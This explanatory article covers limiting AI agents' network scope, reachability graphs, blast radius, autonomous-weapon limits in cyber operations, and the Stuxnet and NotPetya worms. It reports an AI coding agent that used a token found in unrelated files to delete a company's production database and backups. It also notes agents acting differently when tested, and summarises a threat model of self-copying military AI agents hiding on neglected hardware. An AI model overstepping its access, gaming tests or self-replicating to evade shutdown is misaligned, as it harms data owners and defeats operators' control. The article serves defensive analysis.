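# Limiting the scope of AI actions on computer networks, and how failures cascade

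## What it means to limit an AI system's scope on a network

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its operator has authorised for that task. An out-of-scope action is an action on a system or person outside that set, whether or not the agent knew it. Agents already write software, make purchases and send mail for the people who deploy them. In 2026, several agents under test went out of scope and reached real companies' systems.

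Many products let a person limit an agent's scope through settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 16 production systems that let users define which tools, files, networks and computing environments an agent may access. Such settings come from access control, a field about sixty years old. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that agents break one of the field's basic assumptions. A payroll program makes the same few requests every month because its code fixes them, so an administrator can list them in advance. An agent chooses its requests as it works and may revise them partway through.

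### Instructions, permissions and reach

People often confuse what an agent's instructions tell it to do, what its credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access) permit, and what it can actually reach. These can differ widely. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a private area for testing code. When a credential there did not match, the agent searched through unrelated files, found a token with the highest level of access, and used it to delete the live data and the backups stored with it in a single call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue,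 deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

The agent's assignment covered only the staging area, but its token also covered production. The cloud provider's system acted on the token because it had no information about the assignment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes from a nine-second deletion of this kind that a warning in the prompt changes a process's instructions but does not reduce its access. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies the same distinction to job descriptions. An agent told to act as a research analyst can still construct a valid order to buy shares if it has the tools.

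Permissions are usually less precise than the intention behind them. In Wei and Xiong's example, the user's policy allows the agent to send a particular summary to Alice, but the resulting credential allows it to send mail in general. The mail server checks only that the credential is valid, so the restriction to Alice is lost even though every component works as designed.

A program's reach is wider than its permissions because it can act through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. For example, Bob may have no permission to read a file, but he can still read it if Alice has permission and sends him copies. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example on a specialist mailing list: a user with permission to call a service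 that updates a database in response has the authority to make that update. Other writers use "authority" to mean what an agent is allowed to do, which is nearly the opposite, so "reach" is less ambiguous.

Removing tools by name shrinks an AI system's reach less than one might expect. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list its own 143 tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect, such as starting a process or publishing something. Takashita then considered what would happen if an operator removed every tool named for a given effect but left the command line in place. Five of the ten effects would still be possible through the command line. The other five would be blocked because they needed a credential that the command line did not have. The proportion means little, since this was one session and the agent sorted the tools itself from their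 descriptions, but the mechanism is general.

### Why distance does not help

A machine in physical space has limits that its software cannot change. A drone that flies at 60 km/h on a battery lasting 30 minutes can cover 60 × 0.5 = 30 km in still air. A bug may send it to the wrong place within that range, but not 100 km away. Factory robots have similar limits. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, shows a robot arm with a maximum space, a smaller restricted space, and a barrier or scanner guarding the area. Legal limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate also rely on these physical constraints.

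An AI system's reach on a network depends on connections rather than physical distance, so it may be one step away from a server on another continent but unable to reach a machine in the next room. A natural way to map these connections is a directed graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node is a system, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X can send Y something that Y acts on. Y is reachable from X if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y.

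Take four nodes: an agent, a package store (a server from which programs download ready-made software components), the internet, and a payroll server in the same company. The firewall lets the agent connect to the package store and nothing else. The store can connect to the internet, because it fetches new packages there. The payroll server installs its updates from the store. That makes three arrows:

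- agent → package store
- package store → internet
- package store → payroll server

The search for the agent's reach starts at the agent and repeatedly adds every system the arrows lead to. The first round adds the store, the second adds the internet and the payroll server, and the third adds nothing, so the search ends. The agent has permission to use only the store but has a possible route to all three systems. The routes to the internet and the payroll server are indirect paths, which are routes to a forbidden system through a permitted one. The store makes both possible. It is a shared service, and shared services have many arrows because many agents or programs use them.

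The arrow to the payroll server is easy to miss because the payroll server opens the connection. A diagram of which machines may connect to which would show the arrow pointing the other way. Here it points to the payroll server because that server receives software over the connection and runs it.

Harm may not pass along an arrow. The store, for example, might only hand out files and accept no changes from the agent. For that reason, Miller and Shapiro write, reasoning from the arrangement of permissions alone gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The answer is "no" when no chain exists, because nothing the agent does can then affect the payroll server by the modelled routes, however clever the agent is. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the programs along the chain behave.

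The "no" is only as reliable as the map behind it, and a map made at one moment can miss links that are live at other times. Suppose the store connects to the internet for ten minutes each night. An inspector who looks at noon finds no link and wrongly concludes that the network is closed. Takashita shows the effect with four nodes whose links alternate. At even steps, links join 0 to 1 and 2 to 3; at odd steps, they join 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. An inspection at an even step finds no link between the pair {0, 1} and the pair {2, 3}, yet node 0 can reach node 3 in two steps.

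In a small test on a trading application, tracing calls worked better than searching for forbidden names. Takashita planted eight holes in the program, such as a forbidden function called through a helper. A check that traced every chain of calls found all eight, while an older check that searched one file for a list of banned words found two. The perfect score is weaker evidence because Takashita also built the checker, but the gap is easy to explain, since a search for banned words misses any indirect path that uses none of them.

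### The arithmetic of many small gaps

Suppose an agent on an otherwise closed network can use 20 shared services, each with an independent 2% chance of having a flaw that would let the agent reach the outside. The chance that none of them has such a flaw is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one way out is about 33%. With 35 services, it rises to just over 50%.

With a second barrier behind each service, every path out requires two independent flaws. The chance that a given path is open falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chance that at least one is open falls roughly fortyfold, to 1 − 0.9996²⁰, or about 0.8%.

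The 2% is an invented figure, and real services can be much worse. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. About 41% of them exposed tools without any authentication. Missing authentication is not the same as a way out of a closed network, but its frequency suggests that serious flaws may be more common than 2%.

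The weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Suppose the second barrier has a flaw in 25% of the places where the first does, instead of 2%, perhaps because the same team configured both. Each path then fails with probability 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and the chance of a way out rises to about 9.5%, twelve times the earlier answer. If one flaw always opens both barriers, the chance returns to 33% and the second barrier adds no protection.

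PocketOS had such a barrier in its backups, but a backup protects against deletion only if whatever destroys the original leaves the copy intact. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that the provider let a single call wipe both without asking for confirmation. Jarmak finds the same defect in the incident behind the nine-second example, where one credential gave access to two stores that their owner expected to fail separately.

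Dependence between the 20 services has a different effect from dependence between two barriers on one path. If all 20 run identical software and the only possible flaw is in that software, the chance of any way out falls to 2%, but a flaw would open all 20 at once.

### Cascade, contagion and blast radius

Connections between systems can spread accidental failures as well as intrusions. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others, which cause more. If the package store goes down, programs that must install a package before starting cannot run, and anything waiting for those programs stalls too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty specialists that called for analysis of such effects before deployment, including cases where one agent's misconfiguration triggers failures in the agents that depend on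 it.

Contagion is a cascade in which code, an error, a behaviour or something else is copied from one system to the next. It can spread among agents by two routes, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models as separate graphs over the same agents. A compromise passes along a technical link, such as a shared credential or tool, with some probability q. Along a persuasion link, a compromised agent asks its neighbour to do something and words the request so that it looks authorised. The neighbour agrees with probability p and acts using its own legitimate permissions. In the model, an agent that has taken the harmful action by either route can then spread the compromise by both. A firewall diagram would not show the persuasion links, because they depend on which agents can put text where others will read it.

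The blast radius of a component is everything that its failure or compromise can damage. Jarmak adds a useful qualification: it covers what one mistake can reach before someone must give a new authorisation, so an approval step that really blocks an action shortens it. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) turns the idea into a sum. Give every service v a weight w(v) for how much its loss would matter; then

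BR(x) = the sum of w(v) over every v reachable from x.

In the four-node example, suppose the store has a weight of 2, the payroll server 10 and the internet 20, where the internet's weight represents harm to outsiders. The agent's blast radius is then 32. Cutting the store's link to the internet reduces it to 12 without changing the agent's own permissions. The paper then multiplies each component's blast radius by the probability of its compromise. An agent with a radius of 32 and a 10% chance of going wrong contributes 3.2 to the expected damage, while the payroll server, with a radius of 10 and a 1% chance, contributes 0.1. Designers should therefore give the least control to the components most likely to fail. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves within a formal model that when agents pass work to other agents, the blast radius cannot grow along the chain.

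### Ways of keeping an agent in scope

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with two Unix commands that copy a file. "cp" receives two file names, and since the user might name any file, it must run with access to every file the user can access. With "cat" and redirection, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to "cat", which needs no other access. Miller and Shapiro complain that ordinary systems run "cat" with the user's full access anyway.

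Companies have mostly granted access by job role, because nobody could issue a person new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions when a task is assigned. An agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, but this approach would not have helped PocketOS, where a token was already stored in a file the agent could read.

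Wei and Xiong raise a harder objection, which is that an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. An agent writing a report from approved records could draft it on the local machine or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions fitted exactly to the second plan satisfy least privilege but still allow the agent to disclose records that the first plan would have kept local, so someone has to judge the plan as well as the permissions. Permissions can also be too narrow. Jarmak cites a company whose narrowly permitted agents made decisions from partial information, and recommends broad read access with narrow, temporary write access. However, an agent can disclose anything it can read, so sensitive data needs its own limit.

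Sandboxing means running the agent in an isolated computing environment meant to keep its effects inside. Mistakes should then do little damage, since an agent that deletes every file in a disposable copy has harmed nobody. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe containment as nested layers, from the single process through files and network access to limits on the rate of calls and on spending. All this assumes that the isolating software has no usable flaw and is configured the way its operators believe it is. It also depends on what the sandbox lets through, so a sandbox with access to a package store is no more isolated than the store is. Stricter isolation also makes the agent less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a locked-down scope for standardised work such as claims processing, and acknowledges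 that this makes the agent far less general.

Monitoring means watching an agent's actions, stated reasoning or network traffic to flag or stop it. It can catch problems that access restrictions miss, such as misuse of a permitted tool. It works only if the monitor sees the relevant evidence, recognises it and acts in time, which may mean within seconds. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may act faster than a person can review, and that another company may hold the logs. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean test record provides less assurance (evidence that a system will stay within stated limits). Checking an action at the point where it takes effect removes some of the timing problem. In Shajari's example, an agent's order is approved and queued, new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and a gateway rejects the order because its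 approval is out of date. Shajari tested this kind of rejection only against a simulated broker.

A formal constraint is a limit whose consequences someone has proved mathematically from a model of the system. The "no" in the graph example is a small case of this. The proof holds whatever the agent's intentions or skill, but it applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. Wei and Xiong attach a condition to each of their five theorems. One shows that checks on an agent's actions are sound, provided that the description of each tool's effects is true. Another shows that agents sharing a budget cannot overspend it, provided that the system reserves money in a single indivisible step. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels, which are hidden ways of signalling outside the official rules, out of their model. A model can also be incomplete because of an ordinary oversight. When Takashita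 ran the path checker on a second program, it found only three of the 11 exposed functions that could reach a dangerous operation, because it did not recognise two common ways of writing a connection.

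## Limits on autonomous weapons and why they transfer poorly to cyber operations

Once activated, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human decisions. Some naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles work this way, as do drones that circle an area until they detect a radar. The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the exact target or moment of attack, so the main proposals for regulating these weapons limit the conditions in which they operate.

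The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, published the best-known set of limits on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It asked states to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area, scale and situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. It also wanted a human supervisor who could step in and switch the weapon off.

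A UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), has been drafting similar rules. Its December working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), flatly prohibits using such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The specific limits are softer. States "should" restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter, be able to deactivate it in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

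### How the limits make a weapon's effects predictable

Suppose a drone hunts for mobile military radars over a stretch of countryside. N civilian vehicles are there at launch, and r more drive in every hour. The drone flies for T hours, mistakes a fraction e of the civilian vehicles it sees for radars, and carries K warheads. If it sees each vehicle once, the expected number of wrongful strikes is at most

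e × (N + rT), and never more than K.

In an invented example with ten vehicles at launch (N), four arrivals an hour (r) and a 1% error rate (e), a half-hour flight (T) gives 0.01 × (10 + 2) = 0.12 expected wrongful strikes. A 24-hour flight gives 0.01 × (10 + 96) = 1.06. Each proposed limit acts on at least one of the terms. A small area keeps N low and lets the commander count what is there before launch. A short duration keeps rT low, so the count stays fairly current. Restricting the type of target lowers e, because a warship is easier to tell apart from civilian objects than a truck is. The limit on scale is K. Restricting use to situations such as open sea away from shipping lanes brings N and r close to zero.

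The type of target also matters because some objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of an army that borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers, which makes it a lawful target, and returns it before the strike. The weapon identifies the bus correctly but still hits a civilian object. Tanks, warships and military radars are "military objectives by nature" and seldom change status, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to them.

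### What stands in for each limit on a network

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out a task through computer networks without real-time human control. It may be a program with fixed rules or an AI agent. A commander can apply a version of every limit above to it, but most of these versions depend on facts about someone else's network.

The nearest equivalent of an area is a list of network addresses, or a network segment, which is a group of machines behind a common barrier. An address list works well if the enemy's own military runs the network and rarely changes it. It works less well on commercial networks, where providers reassign addresses and many customers may share one. If providers reassign 1% of the addresses on a list of 200 each day, then after 30 days they will have reassigned about 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% of the list, or 52 addresses, at least once. A segment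 is a more reliable limit if nothing connects it to other segments, but one shared update server, like the package store in the payroll example, is enough to let effects spread beyond it.

A time limit can be applied to a program as an expiry date, after which the program will not run. The check is simple and usually works if the machine's clock is right. However, a time limit on a drone also caps its range, whereas a program that tries 10,000 machines a second can try 18 million in half an hour. Expiry also does not undo what the program has already done. Files that it deleted stay deleted, and a pump that it switched off stays off until someone restarts it. The UN draft's requirement of timely deactivation is also hard to apply to programs, because a recall order needs a working connection, which a program inside a closed network may not have.

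To limit the type of target, a program can inspect the machine it has landed on (the host) and act only if it finds particular software or equipment. This can be much more exact than identifying a target by camera. A host check can require one model of controller with one arrangement of attached motors, and Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, included checks of this kind. But the check only identifies equipment, while the equipment's legal status as a target depends on what it is for. The same controller may run in a munitions plant and a waterworks. A rented server is an even clearer example than the ICRC's bus, because an army may use it on Monday and a hospital on Tuesday with no change to the hardware. Hardly any ordinary computers are military by nature, so the ICRC's proposed restriction, applied to networks, would exclude most of the targets a cyber force might want,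 leaving a few such as the computer inside an air-defence radar.

A program also usually has to get into a machine before it can inspect it closely, whereas a drone can look at a bus from a kilometre away. The program may therefore intrude on a thousand civilian machines to find one military one, even if it does nothing further to them.

Limits on scale transfer worst when a program copies itself. A drone with two warheads cannot make a third, but a cap written into a self-copying program applies to each copy separately. A rule of "at most three copies each" therefore allows up to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 programs after five generations and 88,573 after ten. To fix the total in advance, the designer must also cap the number of generations. The copies could instead report to a central counter, but then each needs a connection to it. A program that runs in one place and never copies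 itself avoids the problem, and its operator can limit the number of actions it takes much as a magazine limits the number of shots a gun can fire.

An earlier draft rule from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) would have let states keep unlawful autonomous weapons only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the minimum quantity necessary. A limit on quantity suits physical weapons but does little to restrict software, because anyone with one copy can make as many more as they want.

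The last limit, on the situation of use, requires a network with no civilians on it, the equivalent of an empty sea. Some exist, such as closed military networks with their own cables. Otherwise, armed forces use commercial cables, cloud services and software, so civilians are nearly always present, including some in countries that have no part in the war. An army's email may be stored in a data centre two borders away, beside the records of local businesses, and an operation that deletes the email takes effect in the country where the data centre is located. A drone would have to physically cross those borders to reach the data centre, and might not have the range.

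### What the law requires

International humanitarian law already contains the duties that these limits serve. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that users cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Under the Protocol, attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

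A commander who releases an autonomous program has to make most of these judgements in advance. Approving a list of servers may satisfy the duty to verify targets on the day of release, but the approval becomes less reliable as the list goes out of date. The duty to cancel is even harder to meet, because someone must be watching the program and able to call it back. Both problems are reasons to give the program an early expiry date and few targets.

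These rules apply only to operations that legally count as "attacks." Firing a missile plainly does, and states and scholars broadly agree that a cyber operation does too if it can be expected to injure people or physically damage objects. They disagree about operations that only wipe data or stop a system from working, which are more common. On the narrow reading, which excludes such operations, a program could erase a city's property records without triggering the rules on indiscriminate attacks.

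Many governments think autonomy does not change the law itself. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding instruments on autonomous weapons because they consider existing law sufficient. The argument is that the law binds people and governs results, whatever tool they use. A commander who releases a weapon that nobody can control has broken the rules on indiscriminate attacks, whether the weapon is a virus, a drifting mine or an AI agent. History supports this view for cyber operations, because programs have spread without human control since the 1980s and they raise the familiar legal question of whether their effects were foreseeable.

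The argument is right about the standard but leaves out how a commander would show that a particular program meets it. If the program follows a fixed set of rules, an expert can read them and work out, at least roughly, what it will do on a given machine. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so the expert has to rely on test results alone. The commander has the same duty in both cases, but the evidence needed to meet it is much harder to get for an AI agent.

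Automatic counter-attack, where a defensive system strikes back at the source of an intrusion, is the hardest case to make lawful. Intruders commonly work through hijacked machines, so the apparent source may be a clinic in a neutral country. International law permits countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful) only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and a state that takes them against the wrong target acts unlawfully itself. Force in self-defence requires an armed attack, which few intrusions amount to. It must also be necessary, and it may not be if the defender could have blocked the traffic. A system that strikes back within milliseconds must judge all of this correctly without time to investigate.

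Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published in 2017 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts Edward Snowden's allegation that an American programme called MonsterMind might come to include an automatic strike-back, and his warning that an error in it could start a war by accident. Vignard also notes that network defences already react too fast for people to observe in real time. Most of these reactions raise few legal problems, because defenders who block traffic or disconnect their own machines are acting on their own property and do not need to know who the attacker is.

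### The case that military cyber agents threaten infrastructure

If a program's limits are this dependent on software, losing control of one could be worse than losing control of a drone. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that it could be catastrophic. They note that a rogue drone or robot tank soon stops because it needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and they compare the result to an industrial accident. Software has no such needs. An AI agent that copied itself across the world's networks could survive the loss of any one machine, and defenders could never be sure they had found the last copy.

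The other half of the argument is about why states would use such agents. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim them at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening these can coerce an enemy. Small states might also want an automatic retaliation system that would work even after their leaders were dead. Rivalry would push governments to deploy the agents before testing them enough.

To argue that such agents are feasible, they go through the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, from gathering information to carrying out the final objective, and cite AI tools that can perform or assist with each. In mid-2025 they judged the final stage to be the weak one, since no reliable system could yet plan and run a whole operation alone. Agents under test have since broken into real companies' systems without anyone directing each step, which supports the argument that such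 agents are feasible.

The claim about logistics is weaker, because a large model needs specialised chips and electricity. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of five 80-gigabyte chips. These chips are expensive, so their owners have reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

Dubber and Lazar answer a version of this objection. They point to thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks undetected, and suggest that an agent could put full copies of its model only on idle or neglected hardware and leave tiny programs elsewhere. The thefts show that a model could be moved unnoticed, but not that it could run unnoticed for months. The plan also depends on relatively few machines to run the model, and defenders could look for them. Splitting the model across many smaller machines would avoid this,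 but they concede that it would be slow and hard to coordinate.

Dubber and Lazar's reply to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile has a similar gap. They observe that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage with a few hundred kilobytes of code each and no ability to adapt. But those worms spread so widely partly because they were small enough to run on almost any office computer. A large model can adapt, but it is too big to run on those machines. The danger they describe requires a program that is both adaptable and small, so it will grow as smaller models become more capable.

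Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophic risk as one of low or unknown probability with enormous losses, so their conclusion does not depend on the event being likely. It does depend heavily on the agent being able to copy itself, since they write that a lone model in one data-centre rack is as fragile as any single autonomous weapon. A state could therefore keep the model on its own servers and have it work remotely, so that the operator could stop the agent by cutting the connection. Whatever the agent had already planted on other machines would remain. They doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and hard to inspect, and because code leaks. They also recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate segments and making sure that people can run pumps and power lines by hand, which would be sensible even if the agents never appeared.

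### Where digital limits can be stronger

Physical limits are less reliable than the comparison so far suggests. A drone's perimeter is normally a boundary set in software, which the drone checks against its estimated position. Jamming can block satellite navigation, and false signals can make the drone miscalculate its position, so that it leaves the permitted area without failing any internal check. Cameras misidentify vehicles, especially when an enemy disguises them. Fuel and ammunition still limit what the drone can do, but it may have a range of 30 km and a permitted area of only 5 km.

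A disconnected computer network, by contrast, allows kinds of checking that no battlefield does. Its owner can list every machine on it, and no new ones join, so in the drone formula N is known exactly and r is zero. The owner can also save a copy of the whole network, run a program on it, compare every file before and after, then restore the copy and start again, whereas a strike on a village can't be undone and repeated.

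Repeated runs also let testers estimate how often a program will exceed its limits. If it stays within them in 1,000 independent runs, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it would exceed them in fewer than 3 runs per 1,000 under the same conditions. Comparable evidence about a missile would require firing 1,000 of them. The UN draft calls for testing that includes realistic simulations, and the ICRC also wants tests in variable environments. Both are easier to do with software, although the results are weaker evidence if an agent detects that it is being tested.

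All of these advantages depend on control of the network. The owner must know that the list is complete, that the network is disconnected and that the saved copy is clean. An attacker knows none of this about an enemy's network and cannot reset it after a mistake. A weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition whoever controls the territory, but digital limits work much better in defence and testing, on machines the operator owns, than in an attack on someone else's.

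### The UN talks and whether they cover cyber operations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The draft that the expert group's chair circulated in July 2026 no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for that restriction to be restored and for a ban on weapons that target people.

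In September, the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. According to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further. The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

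The treaty's members then met in Geneva and, on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it.

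Neither the December 2025 draft nor the reported November mandate mentions cyber operations. Related work also assumes physical weapons. A UNIDIR manual presented to delegates in March 2026 covers scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 2017 Vignard found that the UN's talks on cyber security ran separately from those on weapons, involved different officials, and had not discussed human control. The United States had also excluded cyber systems from its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard this was because including them would have delayed an urgent policy.

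The wording of the December draft leaves more room for including software than the negotiators' habits do. The draft describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "weapons and technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and it includes systems that only damage objects. A program that finds and wrecks power-station controllers would fit this description if a program can be a weapon, but the draft does not define "weapon". The chair's remarks on the last day of the September session, recorded in another automatic UN transcript, slightly strengthen the case for including such programs, because the chair said that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended.

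The same remarks imply a difference between address lists and host checks. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that people have selected, such as one formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the second clearly falls under the definition. By analogy, a program that attacks twelve servers chosen by a commander might fall outside the rules, while one told to attack any machine running a certain controller would be covered if states agree to count software at all.

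## Stuxnet and NotPetya, two programs that spread past their targets

Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, attacked a class of targets by searching for a certain kind of equipment and sabotaging only that. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017 and destroyed data on the machines it reached. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Neither contained any AI, but both acted without an operator and had their limits written into their code, so they are useful precedents for an AI agent that has to keep itself in scope.

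### The limits built into Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where small industrial computers called controllers run the centrifuges. Engineers usually program such controllers from computers with no internet connection, so Stuxnet's creators could not count on steering it remotely. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), they put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. It spread over local networks and USB sticks until it reached the right machine.

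One limit in Stuxnet restricted what it would damage. It targeted only a particular model of controller, and only when that controller was connected to at least 33 motor drives from a Finnish manufacturer, an Iranian one, or both. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they ran at the expected speeds before interfering with them.

Stuxnet also had limits on how it copied itself. It deleted itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers. An infected computer copied it to new sticks for only 21 days. After 24 June 2012, it would not install itself.

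Stuxnet spread beyond its target despite its limits on copying. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with network addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran, and roughly 40,000 were elsewhere. The true total was probably higher, since Symantec could count only computers that could contact the attackers' servers.

Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections to ten initial infections in five organisations with a presence in Iran. The cap of three computers per USB stick could not prevent this spread because it did not limit the total number of infections or apply to copying over local networks.

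*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz to contractors who connected their infected laptops to other clients' networks. Other contractors picked up the program there and carried it further. Some of them used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of a local network, and this took the program across continents. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape onto the internet, because the program never tried random internet addresses and spread only within networks that its hosts already trusted.

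Symantec described the extra infections as unintentional side effects, though it said Stuxnet's developers might have considered them necessary. Langner thinks the developers expected them, because the program sent the addresses of infected machines back to its operators. That feature is weak evidence that they expected the spread, since it would also have helped them follow the program's progress inside Natanz. But the developers chose to send a self-copying program in through contractors, so they could hardly have expected it to stay in one plant.

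### Wide spread with narrow damage

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) names Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and estimates that it delayed the Iranian programme by two years. He thinks Stuxnet's creators meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually and make the failures look like poor engineering. Destroying them all at once would have gained little, since Iran had about 4,000 running in mid-2010 and another 5,000 in storage.

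Stuxnet's sabotage routine had nothing to act on in computers without the right equipment attached. The limits on where the program spread failed, but the limit on what it damaged mostly held, so tens of thousands of unintended infections did not cause damage on the same scale. Owners of the infected computers still had to remove it, and anyone who obtained a copy could study its methods.

Luck also played some part. Symantec found remnants of a second, unfinished sabotage routine. If a controller happened to have a data block with a certain number, this code would accidentally overwrite three bytes of it, which could disrupt whatever the controller was running.

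Making the equipment check accurate also took a lot of effort. Symantec estimated that the work took five to ten core developers about six months and required a replica of the target's control equipment. Langner argues that the developers must also have tested the program on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Few people who release a program onto a network will know their target that well.

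The attackers also had no way to call the attack off. Langner found no command in the program to disable the code already on infected controllers. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the attackers' servers, which ended their remaining control over the copies there. Those copies could keep spreading for another 22 months, until the end date. The program had spread unrecognised until June 2010, when researchers first reported it, a year after the earliest known copy of that version. Someone had uploaded an older version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and antivirus companies took six years to identify it.

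### How a Ukrainian software update reached firms worldwide

NotPetya began with M.E.Doc, one of two accounting packages that Ukraine required companies doing business there to use, according to the news report *'Russian military behind NotPetya attacks'*. The security company ESET (2017) found that attackers had gained access to the server that distributed M.E.Doc's updates. On 27 June 2017 they sent a malicious update, which customers' computers installed automatically. The program then spread from each of those computers to others on the same local network, partly by using credentials it found along the way. It encrypted the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no key to restore them.

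ESET had missed an earlier warning. On 18 May, different ransomware began to spread among M.E.Doc users. It infected few machines, so ESET assumed that the attackers had tricked people with emails. ESET connected this ransomware to the update server only after NotPetya.

NotPetya's spread was limited to machines on its local network, unlike that of WannaCry, a worm from the previous month that had attacked machines across the open internet. But many foreign companies had VPN links to branches or business partners in Ukraine, so their "local" networks crossed the border. Within that limit, the program could still spread from the update server to a Ukrainian office, then to a head office abroad, and then to branches on other continents. It disabled computers in about 60 countries, according to DW, although PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity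 incidents* cites an ESET estimate that 80% of infections were in Ukraine.

Stuxnet had spread past its target for the same reason, but it checked for specific equipment before doing damage. NotPetya had no comparable check, so it could damage a shipping company's computers as well as a Ukrainian ministry's.

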